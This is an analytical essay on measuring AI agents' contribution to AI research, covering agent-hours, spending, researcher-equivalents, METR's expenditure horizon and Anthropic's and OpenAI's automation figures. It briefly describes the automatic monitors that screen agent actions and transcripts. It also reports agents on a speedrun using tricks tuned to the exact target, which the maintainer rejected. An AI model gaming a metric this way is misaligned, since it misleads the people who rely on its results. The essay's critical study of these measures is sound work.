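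Researchers sometimes have agents duplicate work on purpose. A researcher may ask five agents to fix the same bug and keep the best version, which is sensible if an agent's time costs much less than hers. The log then records five times the runtime for one fix. Agents can also duplicate work by accident, when two researchers delegate the same analysis without knowing it.

Finally, an agent-hour is not a fixed amount of work. In one hour, an agent may write a program that would take a person two days, or it may struggle with something a person could do in ten minutes. Faster agents also need fewer hours for the same work. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip cut the delay in producing output by a factor of 1.7 to 3.6 in a benchmark, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. Agents running on such chips could do the same research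 in fewer agent-hours, and someone who looked only at runtime would think the laboratory had cut back on agents.

Counting tokens instead of hours avoids the problem of agents working at different speeds, but a longer answer isn't necessarily more valuable. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a very small fraction of the tokens its agents produced. Owen's interviewees said that planning takes people little time too, but they still considered it very important.

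### List price is neither cost nor value

The median agent use per OpenAI researcher is worth $2,400 a day at list prices, which are not what OpenAI pays. The Russian report mistakenly gives this figure as OpenAI's average cost.

The average must have been higher. If a tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 a day and the next four tenths used at least $2,400, the average was at least 0.1 × $23,000 + 0.4 × $2,400 = $3,260 a day, even if everyone else used nothing. Dividing that by 45.6 agent-hours gives at least $71 per agent-hour, assuming both figures cover the same people and days. In a research project that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents ran for 800 hours and used roughly $18,000 of compute, or about $22.50 an hour, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code and the world*.

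A list price is what an outside customer would pay. OpenAI pays for chips, electricity and staff, and these costs can fall while the price stays the same. The Tribune quotes the company as saying that one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, helped reduce the cost of serving its models by 20%. The true cost can also be higher than the list price. If chips are scarce, an agent uses compute that could have gone to an experiment or a paying customer, and the true cost is the value of that other use.

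List prices also change for reasons unrelated to research. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens every* cites an index in which the price of a million tokens fell from over $2 in June 2026 to 99 cents on 5 September. A company that paid those prices and used the same number of tokens in both months would have spent less than half as much in September, even if its agents did exactly the same work. If it had moved to a more expensive model instead, its spending would have risen whether or not the research improved.

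Spending is evidence of value when buyers compare what they pay with what they get. Researchers whose employer pays for the tokens have little reason to make that comparison, and some employers have discouraged it. According to ITPro, Uber gave its staff incentives for "tokenmaxxing" (using as many tokens as possible), went through its annual AI budget in four months, and then introduced spending caps. Agent spending is even less informative when staff know that their managers want it to be high.

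METR (2026) has proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure that links spending to results. It is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget and the human is cheaper above it. The spending includes human labour, compute for experiments and the cost of running the agent.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes how METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that human contributors needed roughly 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. The agents could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. The estimated horizons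 ranged from $0 to $3,300.

METR considers the human figure very uncertain, and OpenAI's researchers had newer models by October. The competition was also a hard test, since the agents started from a program that people had already improved dozens of times. But it shows that two agents with the same budget can make very different amounts of progress, including none. The median OpenAI researcher's $2,400 a day would pay for 16 hours of human work at METR's hourly rate, but the agents don't necessarily do that much work.

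### More code and more experiments

OpenAI also measures what researchers and their agents produce. Code per active contributor has risen several-fold from its pre-2025 level, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began collecting this data in January 2025.

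These counts still measure activity, but they are closer to results than runtime is, because an agent that spends a day failing to start an experiment adds nothing to the number of experiments. OpenAI says the rise in experiments correlates with the use of its coding agent, Codex, but also that its available compute has grown significantly since 2025. If a laboratory doubles its compute and its researchers run twice as many experiments of the same size, they might have done the same without agents.

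The number of experiments per active experimenter can also rise while compute stays constant, if people split one large experiment into ten small ones. This may be an improvement, since small experiments can rule out bad ideas with little compute. It may also mean that agents make experiments so easy to start that people think less about whether they need them. And the number can rise because people who rarely run experiments stop running any, since the average then leaves them out.

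Another OpenAI indicator, demand for human technical help, gives better evidence that agents are useful, at least for this kind of work. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with experiments that weren't working. Attendance declined in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in a main internal technical support channel, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel with human staff. Researchers would presumably go back to their colleagues if the agents' answers didn't help, so this indicator reflects whether people found the agents' work good enough to use, which runtime does not.

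### Useful agent-hours

To get from runtime to something like output, we need to know how much of the agents' work people used and how much human work it replaced. A useful agent-hour is one whose result was correct and was used. Then

human-equivalent hours = agent-hours × share that was useful × human hours replaced by each useful agent-hour

OpenAI's August ratio was 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays per human workday, or 24.8 agent-hours. If 40% of those hours (9.9) are useful and each useful hour replaces two hours of skilled human work, the agents contribute about 20 human-equivalent hours per human workday, or two and a half extra workdays.

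If instead only 15% of the agent-hours are useful, the useful hours fall to 3.7. If each of those hours replaces half an hour of human work, perhaps because agents spend much of their time waiting, the contribution falls to about 1.9 human-equivalent hours.

| | Optimistic assumptions | Pessimistic assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours per human workday | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Useful share (assumed) | 40% | 15% |
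| Useful agent-hours | 9.9 | 3.7 |
| Human hours replaced by each (assumed) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Human-equivalent hours | about 20 | about 1.9 |

Only the first row comes from OpenAI. The percentages and replacement rates are illustrative assumptions, and the true values could lie outside these ranges. The two results differ by more than a factor of ten even though the runtime is identical. In the pessimistic case, a researcher who spent more than 1.9 hours a day instructing agents and checking their work would have lost time by using them.

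More runtime doesn't guarantee more output either. The estimate for October was about 8.0 agent-workdays per human workday, or 64 agent-hours. Under the same optimistic assumptions, the contribution would grow from 20 to 51 human-equivalent hours. But people probably delegate the most suitable tasks first, so the additional hours may be less useful. If the useful share fell from 40% to about 16%, the contribution would still be 20 hours.

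To estimate the useful share of agent-hours, a laboratory could take a random sample of them and follow the results for several weeks. It would record whether someone other than the agent checked that each result was correct, whether the result went into the codebase and stayed there, and whether it changed which experiment the team ran next. The laboratory has to sample hours rather than tasks, because sampling tasks would give too little weight to long failures.

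Negative results make this harder. An agent that shows an idea doesn't work may save the team a month. Human researchers hit dead ends too, and METR's interviewees from the speedrun said most of their time had gone into ideas that failed. If we count an agent's dead ends as useless but include a person's dead ends in the human time that the agent replaces, the comparison is inconsistent. One fair rule would be to count a negative result as useful if it was correct and led the team to drop the idea.

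To measure the replacement rate, a laboratory would have to time skilled people doing a random sample of the agents' tasks by hand, then divide that time by the agent-hours spent on the same tasks, including those of all subagents. This is expensive. Human-equivalent hours also measure the amount of work rather than its value, because agents do some work that nobody would have done by hand. To assess value more directly, OpenAI has asked its staff what they would give up to keep their agents.

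A laboratory's agent logs, code history and experiment records already contain much of the information needed to estimate the useful share, but outsiders don't have this information. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". If a company published the useful share of even a few hundred randomly chosen agent-hours, that would narrow the range of 1.9 to 20 far more than another month of runtime figures could.

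## Can agent work be converted into researcher-equivalents?

Human-equivalent hours tell a research manager how long people would have needed to produce the agents' results. She may care more about how many people she would have to hire to get by without the agents. That number is the researcher-equivalent. If a laboratory has L researchers who use agents, the agents are worth N researcher-equivalents when

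output of L researchers with agents = output of L + N researchers without agents

and both sides have the same amount of compute. Suppose six people with agents get as much done in a quarter as ten people would without them. Then L is 6 and N is 4. The agents' own compute comes out of the shared total, and supervising them comes out of the six people's working day, so N already allows for both costs. It can even be negative, if the agents take chips and attention away from better uses.

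### Extra staff, or the same work by hand

N is distinct from replacement cost, which is the human time the same output would have taken. The two can differ greatly when agents do work that nobody would have assigned to a person.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced a class of errors in the company's API (the interface through which outside software uses its models) by a factor of one thousand. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. Four years is 48 months, so if Claude did everything within April, matching it would have taken 48 engineers working for the whole month.

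But Anthropic lists these fixes among the work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. If it had had 48 more engineers that April, it would have assigned them to work it valued more. The researcher-equivalent of the fixes is the number of extra people whose most useful work would have been worth as much to the company as the fixes were. If managers would have given at most two engineer-months to these errors, N for the month is about 2, and the replacement estimate of 48 is 24 times too high.

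The two months are an illustrative assumption. We know only that nobody had commissioned four years of work on the problem, and companies sometimes neglect valuable maintenance.

Replacement cost also counts the last fix as much as the first. An engineer making 800 fixes in four years would finish about 17 a month, and a sensible one would start with the bugs that cause the most errors. If a few bugs caused most of the errors, one engineer could have got much of the benefit by May.

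Anthropic says the estimate is long because people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in their heads, which makes them slow at fixing other people's bugs. This makes the example an extreme one, because replacing agents takes the most human time on tasks where people are worst compared with agents. A laboratory without agents would also be most likely to skip these tasks.

METR's survey of technical workers roughly measured both quantities. The speed question (median 3x) is close to replacement cost, and the value questions (medians between 1.4x and 2x) are closer to researcher-equivalents. Someone who creates 1.4 to 2 times as much value has the equivalent of 0.4 to 1 extra person, compared with 2 extra people using the speed answer.

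### How many people would double the pace?

Nobody runs a second copy of the laboratory with more staff and no agents, so we can't observe N directly. We could instead start from the laboratory's pace of progress and work out how many people would have produced it. That requires knowing how much faster research goes with more people.

Growth economists often assume

pace ∝ L^λ

where λ, the parallelisation exponent, lies between 0 and 1. It comes from a model of research and economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Jones included it because people who do research at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the staff doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling the staff makes research only 1.41 times as fast.

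Now suppose agents multiply the pace by g. To get the same pace from people alone, the laboratory would need (L + N)^λ = g × L^λ, so

N = L × (g^(1/λ) − 1)

For a laboratory with 100 researchers whose agents double its pace, the answer depends heavily on λ:

| Exponent | Staff needed for twice the pace | Researcher-equivalents of the agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7 times as many | 466 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 times as many | 253 |
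| 0.7 | 2.7 times as many | 169 |
| 1 | 2 times as many | 100 |

The values 0.4 and 0.7 illustrate the sensitivity to λ, which nobody has measured precisely for an AI laboratory. The 0.55 is the exponent on labour in Greenblatt's formula, which Kwa used for Anthropic. When compute stays constant, this exponent plays the same role as λ, but it reflects both duplicated work and the time extra researchers spend waiting for each other's experiments on a fixed number of chips.

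**A large researcher-equivalent can therefore mean that adding people does little to speed up research.** If λ were only 0.1, because compute limits nearly everything, agents that made a laboratory of 100 researchers 10% faster would be equivalent to 159 additional researchers. That number would be correct, but it would not be a sign of rapid progress.

We don't need λ if we start from each person's output. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without any AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. That wording excludes work like the 800 fixes. If each person really does the work of four, 100 researchers do the work of 400, so N is 300 whatever the value of λ.

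How much faster the laboratory moves again depends on the exponent λ. Quadrupling the effective staff multiplies the pace by 1.7 if λ is 0.4, and by 2.6 if it is 0.7. Anthropic itself expects that the true gain in March was somewhat lower than fourfold. OpenAI similarly cautions that, because of bottlenecks, overall progress probably won't keep up with its measures of research activity.

Treating a researcher who has agents as four people also ignores the fact that four people would each have ideas about what to try. One Anthropic employee described the current arrangement as people having the ideas and models implementing, testing and evaluating them about ten times faster than before. This adds a lot of labour, but all of it goes into one person's ideas.

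### Agents that run out of ideas

Suppose an agent can improve a program more than a person could for the same $1,000. METR uses what it calls the apple-picking model to explain why running the agent twice may not double the gain.

In this model, the possible improvements to a program are apples on a tree. Agents pick faster than people but can't reach as high. An agent that starts on a full tree will be well ahead of a person for a while. Then it runs out of apples it can reach, and the person overtakes it. A second copy of the agent doesn't help much, because it can only reach the same apples.

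According to METR, the model predicts that agents beat people at small budgets and fall behind at large ones. It also predicts that agents do worse, relative to people, on a program that other agents have already worked on, but that earlier work by people does not have this effect.

Cunningham, on what he called a very loose reading of the evidence, estimated that the agents of March 2026 could make about as much progress on an optimisation problem as a month of professional work would. After that they would stall until they had a stronger model or better tools. That month, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for about two days on a program that trains a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the training time by roughly 11%. These were mostly adjustments to settings. Karpathy had not found them himself, but he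 didn't consider them groundbreaking.

If agents behave like this, N depends on the period we measure. An agent that does a month's work (about 21 working days) in two days and then stalls is equivalent to ten people over those two days, a third of a person over the quarter, and a twelfth of a person over the year. A company could truthfully report any of these numbers.

N also depends on how many separate problems the laboratory has. A second agent adds another month of work if it takes a new problem, but very little if it works on the same one as the first. With 200 new problems, a laboratory would gain 200 months of work, which is a year's work from about 17 researchers. Running ten times as many agents on those problems might finish the work sooner, but it wouldn't raise the equivalent to 170 researchers.

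A laboratory's progress could look smooth from outside even if each generation of agents stalls on each problem. New models arrive every few months and can make advances that earlier ones couldn't. Discoveries by people can also create new openings for agents, and people use AI in their own work even where an agent alone would get stuck.

One of Anthropic's tests shows how much the starting point matters. Whenever the company releases a model, it asks the model to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast, so the starting code left plenty of easy improvements. Since the comparison with people ends at 4 times, we can't tell from it how many hours of human work the 52-fold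 speedup would replace.

### The expenditure horizon

The expenditure horizon, which METR introduced in July 2026, is the budget at which people overtake an agent on a given problem. To estimate it, METR plots improvement against money spent for the agent and for people, and finds where the two curves cross. The agent's curve rises faster at first and then flattens.

METR tried to convert agent work into researcher-equivalents using the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contributors speed up a shared program that trains a model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records reduced the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

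For the human curve, METR interviewed two contributors who together held 25 of the records. They estimated that six of those records took 142 hours in total and made training 9.8% faster, which is about 14 hours per 1% speedup. METR also had an AI judge read the code and discussion behind every record. The judge estimated 10 hours per 1%, but its estimates for the six records were about 37% below the contributors'. METR corrected for this to get its figure of 16 hours, or about $2,500, per 1%.

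Uncertainty in the correction factor alone means that a 1% gain could have taken anywhere from 11 to 26 hours. The estimate also leaves out some human work. One of the two contributors said he had spent around 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas, which he didn't assign to any single record. At the interviewees' average of 24 hours a record, his 18 records would have taken about 430 hours, so including the background time would more than double his total. METR also doesn't count the research behind ideas that contributors took from published papers. According to the AI judge, an original improvement took about eight times as much effort per 1% gain as one copied from elsewhere.

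In most models of research, including Jones's, improvements can become harder to find as a field advances. METR found no sign of this in the speedrun, where a 1% gain required about the same effort when training took three minutes as when it took one and a half. A straight line is therefore a reasonable approximation of the human curve here, though METR doubts the pattern would hold over a wider range.

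METR tested six models, each starting from the March 2026 record, a training time of about 86 seconds. Each model had five days, 32 chips and a $10,000 budget that covered both experiments and tokens. Because the agents could mistake lucky runs for progress, METR re-ran each promising solution more than 40 times.

These checks left GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 with horizons of zero. The other four models, including GPT-5.2, all had horizons of at least $600.

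METR also estimated the horizons of the two best models under different assumptions about the cost of human progress. Where the curves cross, the agent has made the same gain that people would have made for the same money, so dividing the horizon by the human cost per 1% gives the size of the gain at that point:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: gain at that budget | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: gain at that budget |
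|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

We took the horizons from METR and calculated the gains from them by division, which lets us trace how each agent's progress slowed. GPT-5.5 made nearly all of its progress in its first $2,300 of spending. Another $7,100 added about 0.02 percentage points, while people would have gained 2.8 points for the same money at METR's central estimate. Opus 4.8 leveled off in much the same way. We would expect this if the agents had run out of easy improvements.

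The table also shows that any single figure for the horizon depends heavily on the assumed human cost. Raising that cost tenfold raises the horizon of Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120. METR argues that the comparison between models is more robust than the dollar amounts, but even the order of the two models changes when the assumed human cost is low.

The total gain is less sensitive to these assumptions. At 16 hours per 1%, the 1.5% gain from Opus 4.8 in a five-day run was equivalent to 24 hours of human work, or three working days. The speedrun's maintainer then reviewed the agents' changes for METR. He would have accepted changes accounting for about 60% of the speedup from Opus 4.8 and about 50% of the speedup from GPT-5.5, which leaves the equivalent of roughly 14 and 8 hours of human work, respectively.

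He rejected tricks that depended too closely on the exact target, such as freezing part of the model once it had nearly reached the required accuracy. He called most of the rest "fiddling with knobs" but liked how GPT-5.5 had rewritten the code that loads the training data.

Fourteen hours is far short of a month. One reason may be that the starting program already contained improvements by other AI systems, so some of the easy gains had already been made. The set-up was also wasteful, with agents running so many experiments that these made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a more efficient set-up would have lowered the cost of the gains without making them much larger.

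The results also call for caution because they come from a single high-spending run per model on a single problem, with a language model far smaller than those that laboratories sell. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train their models on the speedrun. METR didn't use the results of earlier runs that started from a November 2024 record because it found signs that the agents were remembering later records. None of the models appeared to know what came after the March 2026 starting point.

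**A laboratory should stop spending on an agent before the horizon, when the next dollar would bring as much progress from a person as from the agent.** At the horizon, the agent has produced what people would have produced for the same money, so the laboratory has saved nothing. Suppose an agent gains 0.8% for $500 and then slows down sharply. People would have charged $2,000 for that gain, so the laboratory saves $1,500 by switching back to people at that point. METR calls this amount the cost saving and considers it closer than the horizon to an agent's economic value. It reports the horizon because the horizon is easier to explain and estimate.

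Neither number is a researcher-equivalent, because METR let the agents work alone, while N compares people who have agents with people who don't. People who choose well when to use an agent should do at least as well as either people or agents alone, and METR notes that agents could still dramatically speed up human work on the speedrun. But people don't always choose well, as the developers in METR's early-2025 trial showed.

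The expenditure horizon will also stop working if agents improve enough, because it exists only when agents' progress flattens before people's does. Otherwise, the two curves may not cross. In that case, METR suggests reporting the cost of a 1% gain from an agent, as it does for people.

### What researchers would give up to keep their agents

People who work with agents every day may judge their value better than any test on a single program can. OpenAI asked members of its research organisation what they would give up for three months to keep access to frontier coding agents. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 101 people took part, and the median answers were 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its available compute.

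The headcount answer converts directly into researcher-equivalents, if we take it at face value. A team of ten that would give up four people to keep its agents values six people with agents as much as ten people without them. N is therefore 4 for the remaining team of six, or about 0.67 extra researchers per person. We don't need λ here, because both sides of the trade are measured in people.

This is within the 0.4 to 1 range from METR's value questions, though the two groups are very different. It is far below the answer from Anthropic's poll. If agents made everyone four times as productive, a team could lose three quarters of its people and still get as much done. Perhaps agents help OpenAI's staff less, but the staff may also have considered what colleagues contribute that agents don't. When OpenAI asked where the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra had come from, its researchers mostly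 credited people.

The two median answers are inconsistent under Greenblatt's formula, which uses exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. Losing 40% of the people would multiply the team's speed by 0.6^0.55 ≈ 0.76, so the agents would have to make the team 32% faster to compensate. Losing 30% of the compute would multiply its speed by 0.7^0.45 ≈ 0.85, so the agents would only have to make it 17% faster.

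The two answers agree if compute matters more than the formula assumes. With exponents of about 0.41 for labour and 0.59 for compute, both imply that agents make a team about 23% faster. Those exponents are plausible for a company where researchers compete for chips, but it is just as possible that people picked two round numbers that felt about right.

Another check is to compare the answer with spending. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at list prices. If that replaces 0.67 of a researcher, replacing a whole researcher costs about $3,600 a day. At those prices, agents would be cheaper than extra staff only if a researcher cost OpenAI more than about $900,000 per year of 250 working days. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices, so using agents may well make sense for the company, but it isn't obvious that they save much money.

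The question could push the answers up in three ways. First, losing agents overnight disrupts people who have organised all their work around them, and three months may be too short to rebuild the old routines. The definition of N uses a team that never had agents, which would not face this disruption. Second, people tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Third, respondents may have had particular colleagues in mind. If the four people whom a team of ten would miss least do only a fifth of its work, giving them up means that the agents make the other six 1.25 times as productive, rather than the 1.67 times implied if all ten did equal work.

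Other features lower the answers. Colleagues leave with knowledge that nobody else has, and their projects stop halfway. Some respondents may have disliked the idea of trading their friends for software, even hypothetically.

The number of researchers a team would trade for its agents doesn't necessarily scale with the number of agents. A team that would give up 40% of its people to keep its current agents wouldn't necessarily give up 80% to have twice as many agents. The first people it gave up may be those whose work agents do well, leaving the people who decide what the agents should do.

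A laboratory could get better evidence by offering each team a real choice between a new position and an additional budget for agents, and varying the size of that budget until teams were evenly split. This would measure the value of a few more agents, which managers need to know when deciding whom to hire, instead of the value of all of them. Teams would still be acting on their opinion of the agents, but they would have a reason to think about it carefully.

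OpenAI also asked researchers to compare the agents with a person, and Infobae reports that 27 of 28 would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. Taken literally, this means the agents are worth more than one engineer to almost every researcher, compared with 0.67 researchers in the headcount answer. The two answers may be consistent, because an engineer who helps with someone else's project isn't the same as a colleague who has her own, and a new helper takes time to brief.

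Near-unanimity also doesn't show that the difference is large. All 27 might switch if OpenAI offered them two engineers, or none might switch even for ten. Asking about two, four and eight engineers would show where their preference changes, and that number would be much closer to a researcher-equivalent.

The wording of the question matters too. Anthropic had asked its own staff whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of work on the tools around the model. METR reports that only 4 of 18 thought it could. A researcher can prefer an agent's help to an engineer's and still think the agent couldn't do a junior colleague's job, because when it helps her, she is still there to choose the tasks and notice the mistakes.

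## How much human direction does agent work still need?

An agent's result usually depends partly on the person who chose the task and caught the mistakes. If agents need constant direction, they can't do more work than people have time to direct. Two measures are meant to capture how much direction agents need. The share of work that agents lead describes how a laboratory divides its work between people and agents. Output per oversight hour is the agents' good results divided by the time people spend specifying, monitoring, steering, reviewing and repairing the agents' work.

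### Levels of automation

To measure what share of its work agents lead, a laboratory needs a list of that work and a definition of leading. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers both. O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 US occupations down into tasks, and economists often use it to study automation. Its task descriptions are too vague for this purpose. For example, one task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers most of what an AI researcher does.

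Epoch AI therefore compiled over sixty tasks specific to AI companies. They fall into six categories: deciding what to work on, designing the research, building code and datasets, running training jobs and hardware, analysing results, and communicating them. Epoch AI then rated how far current AI automates each task, on this scale:

| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
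| AL1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally handy for looking something up or polishing text |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| AL4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
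| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement |

Take the researcher from the first section who wants to replace a model's attention mechanism with sparse attention. When she does it with a chatbot's help, the work is at AL2. When she hands it to an agent overnight, reads the code in the morning and asks for changes, it is at AL4. If she only glances at the final score, the same agent doing the same work is closer to AL5. **A laboratory can reach a higher level of automation just by supervising less.**

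Epoch AI describes its ratings as quite subjective and its task list as a first attempt, drawn from existing literature and brainstorming. It split a task in two if AI seemed likely to automate the parts at very different times. It also went into more detail on tasks that require taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about those. These choices help forecasters, but they make the list a poor basis for calculating percentages. If Epoch AI had divided the tasks that require taste more coarsely, the share of tasks at AL4 would be different even though the work itself would be the same.

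### Anthropic's Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index that applies Epoch AI's scale to the company's own work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built it by examining internal work records, including Slack messages. Claude did most of the rating. The index put 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

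Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude leads 26% of the work and also collaborates on about 90%. The 90% includes the 26%, though the wording doesn't make this obvious. About two thirds of the work was therefore at AL3, where a person still directs the AI closely, and less than a tenth was at AL2 or below.

Whether AL5 is absent depends partly on how it is defined. Mint reports that AL5 at Anthropic means an AI system identifies a problem, decides what work it needs, and develops, tests and deploys a solution, all without people. Epoch AI's wording requires only that AI carry out a given task from end to end. If somebody asks an agent to run a routine evaluation and the agent does everything else alone, this could count as AL5 on Epoch AI's scale but not on Anthropic's.

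Some of the work behind the rise from under 1% to 26% may have moved only slightly, from just below the boundary between AL3 and AL4 to just above it. Suppose 90% of the work was already at AL3 or above in February, and the rest was at AL2. The average level would then have risen from about 2.9 to about 3.2. The levels aren't equal steps, so this average has no precise meaning, but it shows how a modest change in how people work can produce a large change in the share above a threshold.

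It is hard to tell from the records how much a person directed the work. A rater who reads "Claude fixed the data loader" in a Slack message can't tell whether the engineer asked once and approved the result or corrected Claude repeatedly. And if a newer version of Claude rates more generously, the index will rise even if the work stays the same, unless Anthropic uses the same version to rate both months. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

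Anthropic has checked a similar classifier against automatic activity logs. In a study of how people use Claude Code, a model read each session and labelled it by the kind of work, and more than 90% of the sessions it labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. A comparable check on the Automation Index would count how often a person typed a correction or rejected a change, since code changes alone don't show who led the work.

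Outsiders could also check Claude's ratings. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own employees' access. These evaluators could draw a random sample of the work Claude rated, ask the people involved how much they had directed it, and publish how often their answers matched Claude's ratings.

### Who supervises at AL4?

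At AL4 a person supervises, but people can't watch most of what Anthropic's roughly 30,000 agents do. An automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. A second automatic system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 of those reach a person.

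Business Today reports that one to two transcripts per thousand are flagged. This implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people see about one in a million or fewer by this route. These systems are designed to detect dangerous behaviour, not mediocre research. If the researcher who requested the work doesn't check its quality, there is little reason to expect anyone else will.

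### Twenty-six percent of what?

To combine tasks into one percentage, a laboratory has to decide how much each task counts. It could count every task equally, or weight each one by the hours people spend on it now, or by its human-equivalent time. Suppose a small laboratory has the following month:

| Kind of work | Level | Tasks | Human hours now | Human hours without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
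| Monitoring training runs | AL4 | 40 | 20 | 200 |
| Writing research code | AL3 | 40 | 300 | 900 |
| Choosing experiments | AL2 | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| **Share at AL4** | | **40%** | **4%** | **15%** |

A laboratory could truthfully say that agents lead 40%, 15% or 4% of its work, depending on how it measures the work. These numbers are invented, but gaps like these will be common because agents save people the most time on the tasks that agents lead.

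The choice of weights also affects the trend. If tasks are weighted by current human hours, a task counts for less as agents take it over. If people cut the time they spend on monitoring from 20 hours to two because the agents need less help, the share at AL4 falls from 4% to 0.4%. If every task counts equally, the laboratory can raise the share by having agents do more of what they already do. If agents check the training runs 80 times instead of 40, the share rises from 40% to 57%, even though no other work has changed.

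This is the index-number problem from the discussion of time saved, and the usual remedy applies here too. Anthropic could report how much of the work agents led in February and in August, using February's mix of work for both months, then repeat the comparison using August's mix. If both comparisons showed a large rise, we could be fairly confident that people had handed over work they used to direct closely.

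Internal records give more weight to work that people write about. Owen's interviewees mostly told colleagues about their results in conversation. A decision that two researchers reach over lunch may leave one line in Slack, while an agent's bug fix may leave a long thread, which would make the work look more automated than it is. Agents' work that nobody mentions would make it look less automated.

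Any measure that weights tasks by time will give little weight to a short decision, even if everything else depends on it. Chan and colleagues point out that a laboratory could automate most of its tasks and still have to wait for one human activity, such as setting the direction of research. Automating that activity might speed up progress dramatically but would hardly change the metrics.

### What OpenAI's agents finish on their own

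OpenAI measures how often agents succeed without help. In its November report, OpenAI sorted tasks by how long they would take a person and gave these estimates:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

This is a stricter test than AL4, which allows a person to correct the agent along the way. An agent that finishes a job after one correction may have led the work by Anthropic's definition, but OpenAI wouldn't count it as having succeeded alone. Anthropic's percentage also covers all the AI R&D work it measured, whereas OpenAI's covers only the work researchers gave to agents. If OpenAI's researchers delegated a third of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents would complete about 15% of all such tasks unaided. The 46% therefore doesn't show that OpenAI has automated more of its research than Anthropic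 has. But the two companies used different methods and both found a large change within about half a year, so the rise in Anthropic's index is less likely to come entirely from how Claude rated the work.

Agents' success varies widely with the kind of work. The figures for the broader categories in this table come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and cover August to October. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* adds the figures for technical questions and for building environments, the simulated settings used to train or test models.

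| Kind of work | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Agents succeed more than twice as often at monitoring experiments as at launching them, possibly because a launch fails if any one of many settings is wrong. Monitoring may also be easy to get right by default. If three quarters of training runs had no problems, an agent that always reported no problems would be right 75% of the time. To judge the 79% success rate for monitoring, we would need to know how often agents noticed the runs that were going wrong.

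Infobae reports that OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Suppose they delegate only two kinds of task, monitoring (79% success) and inference code (25% success). If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%, even though the agents have not improved at either kind of task.

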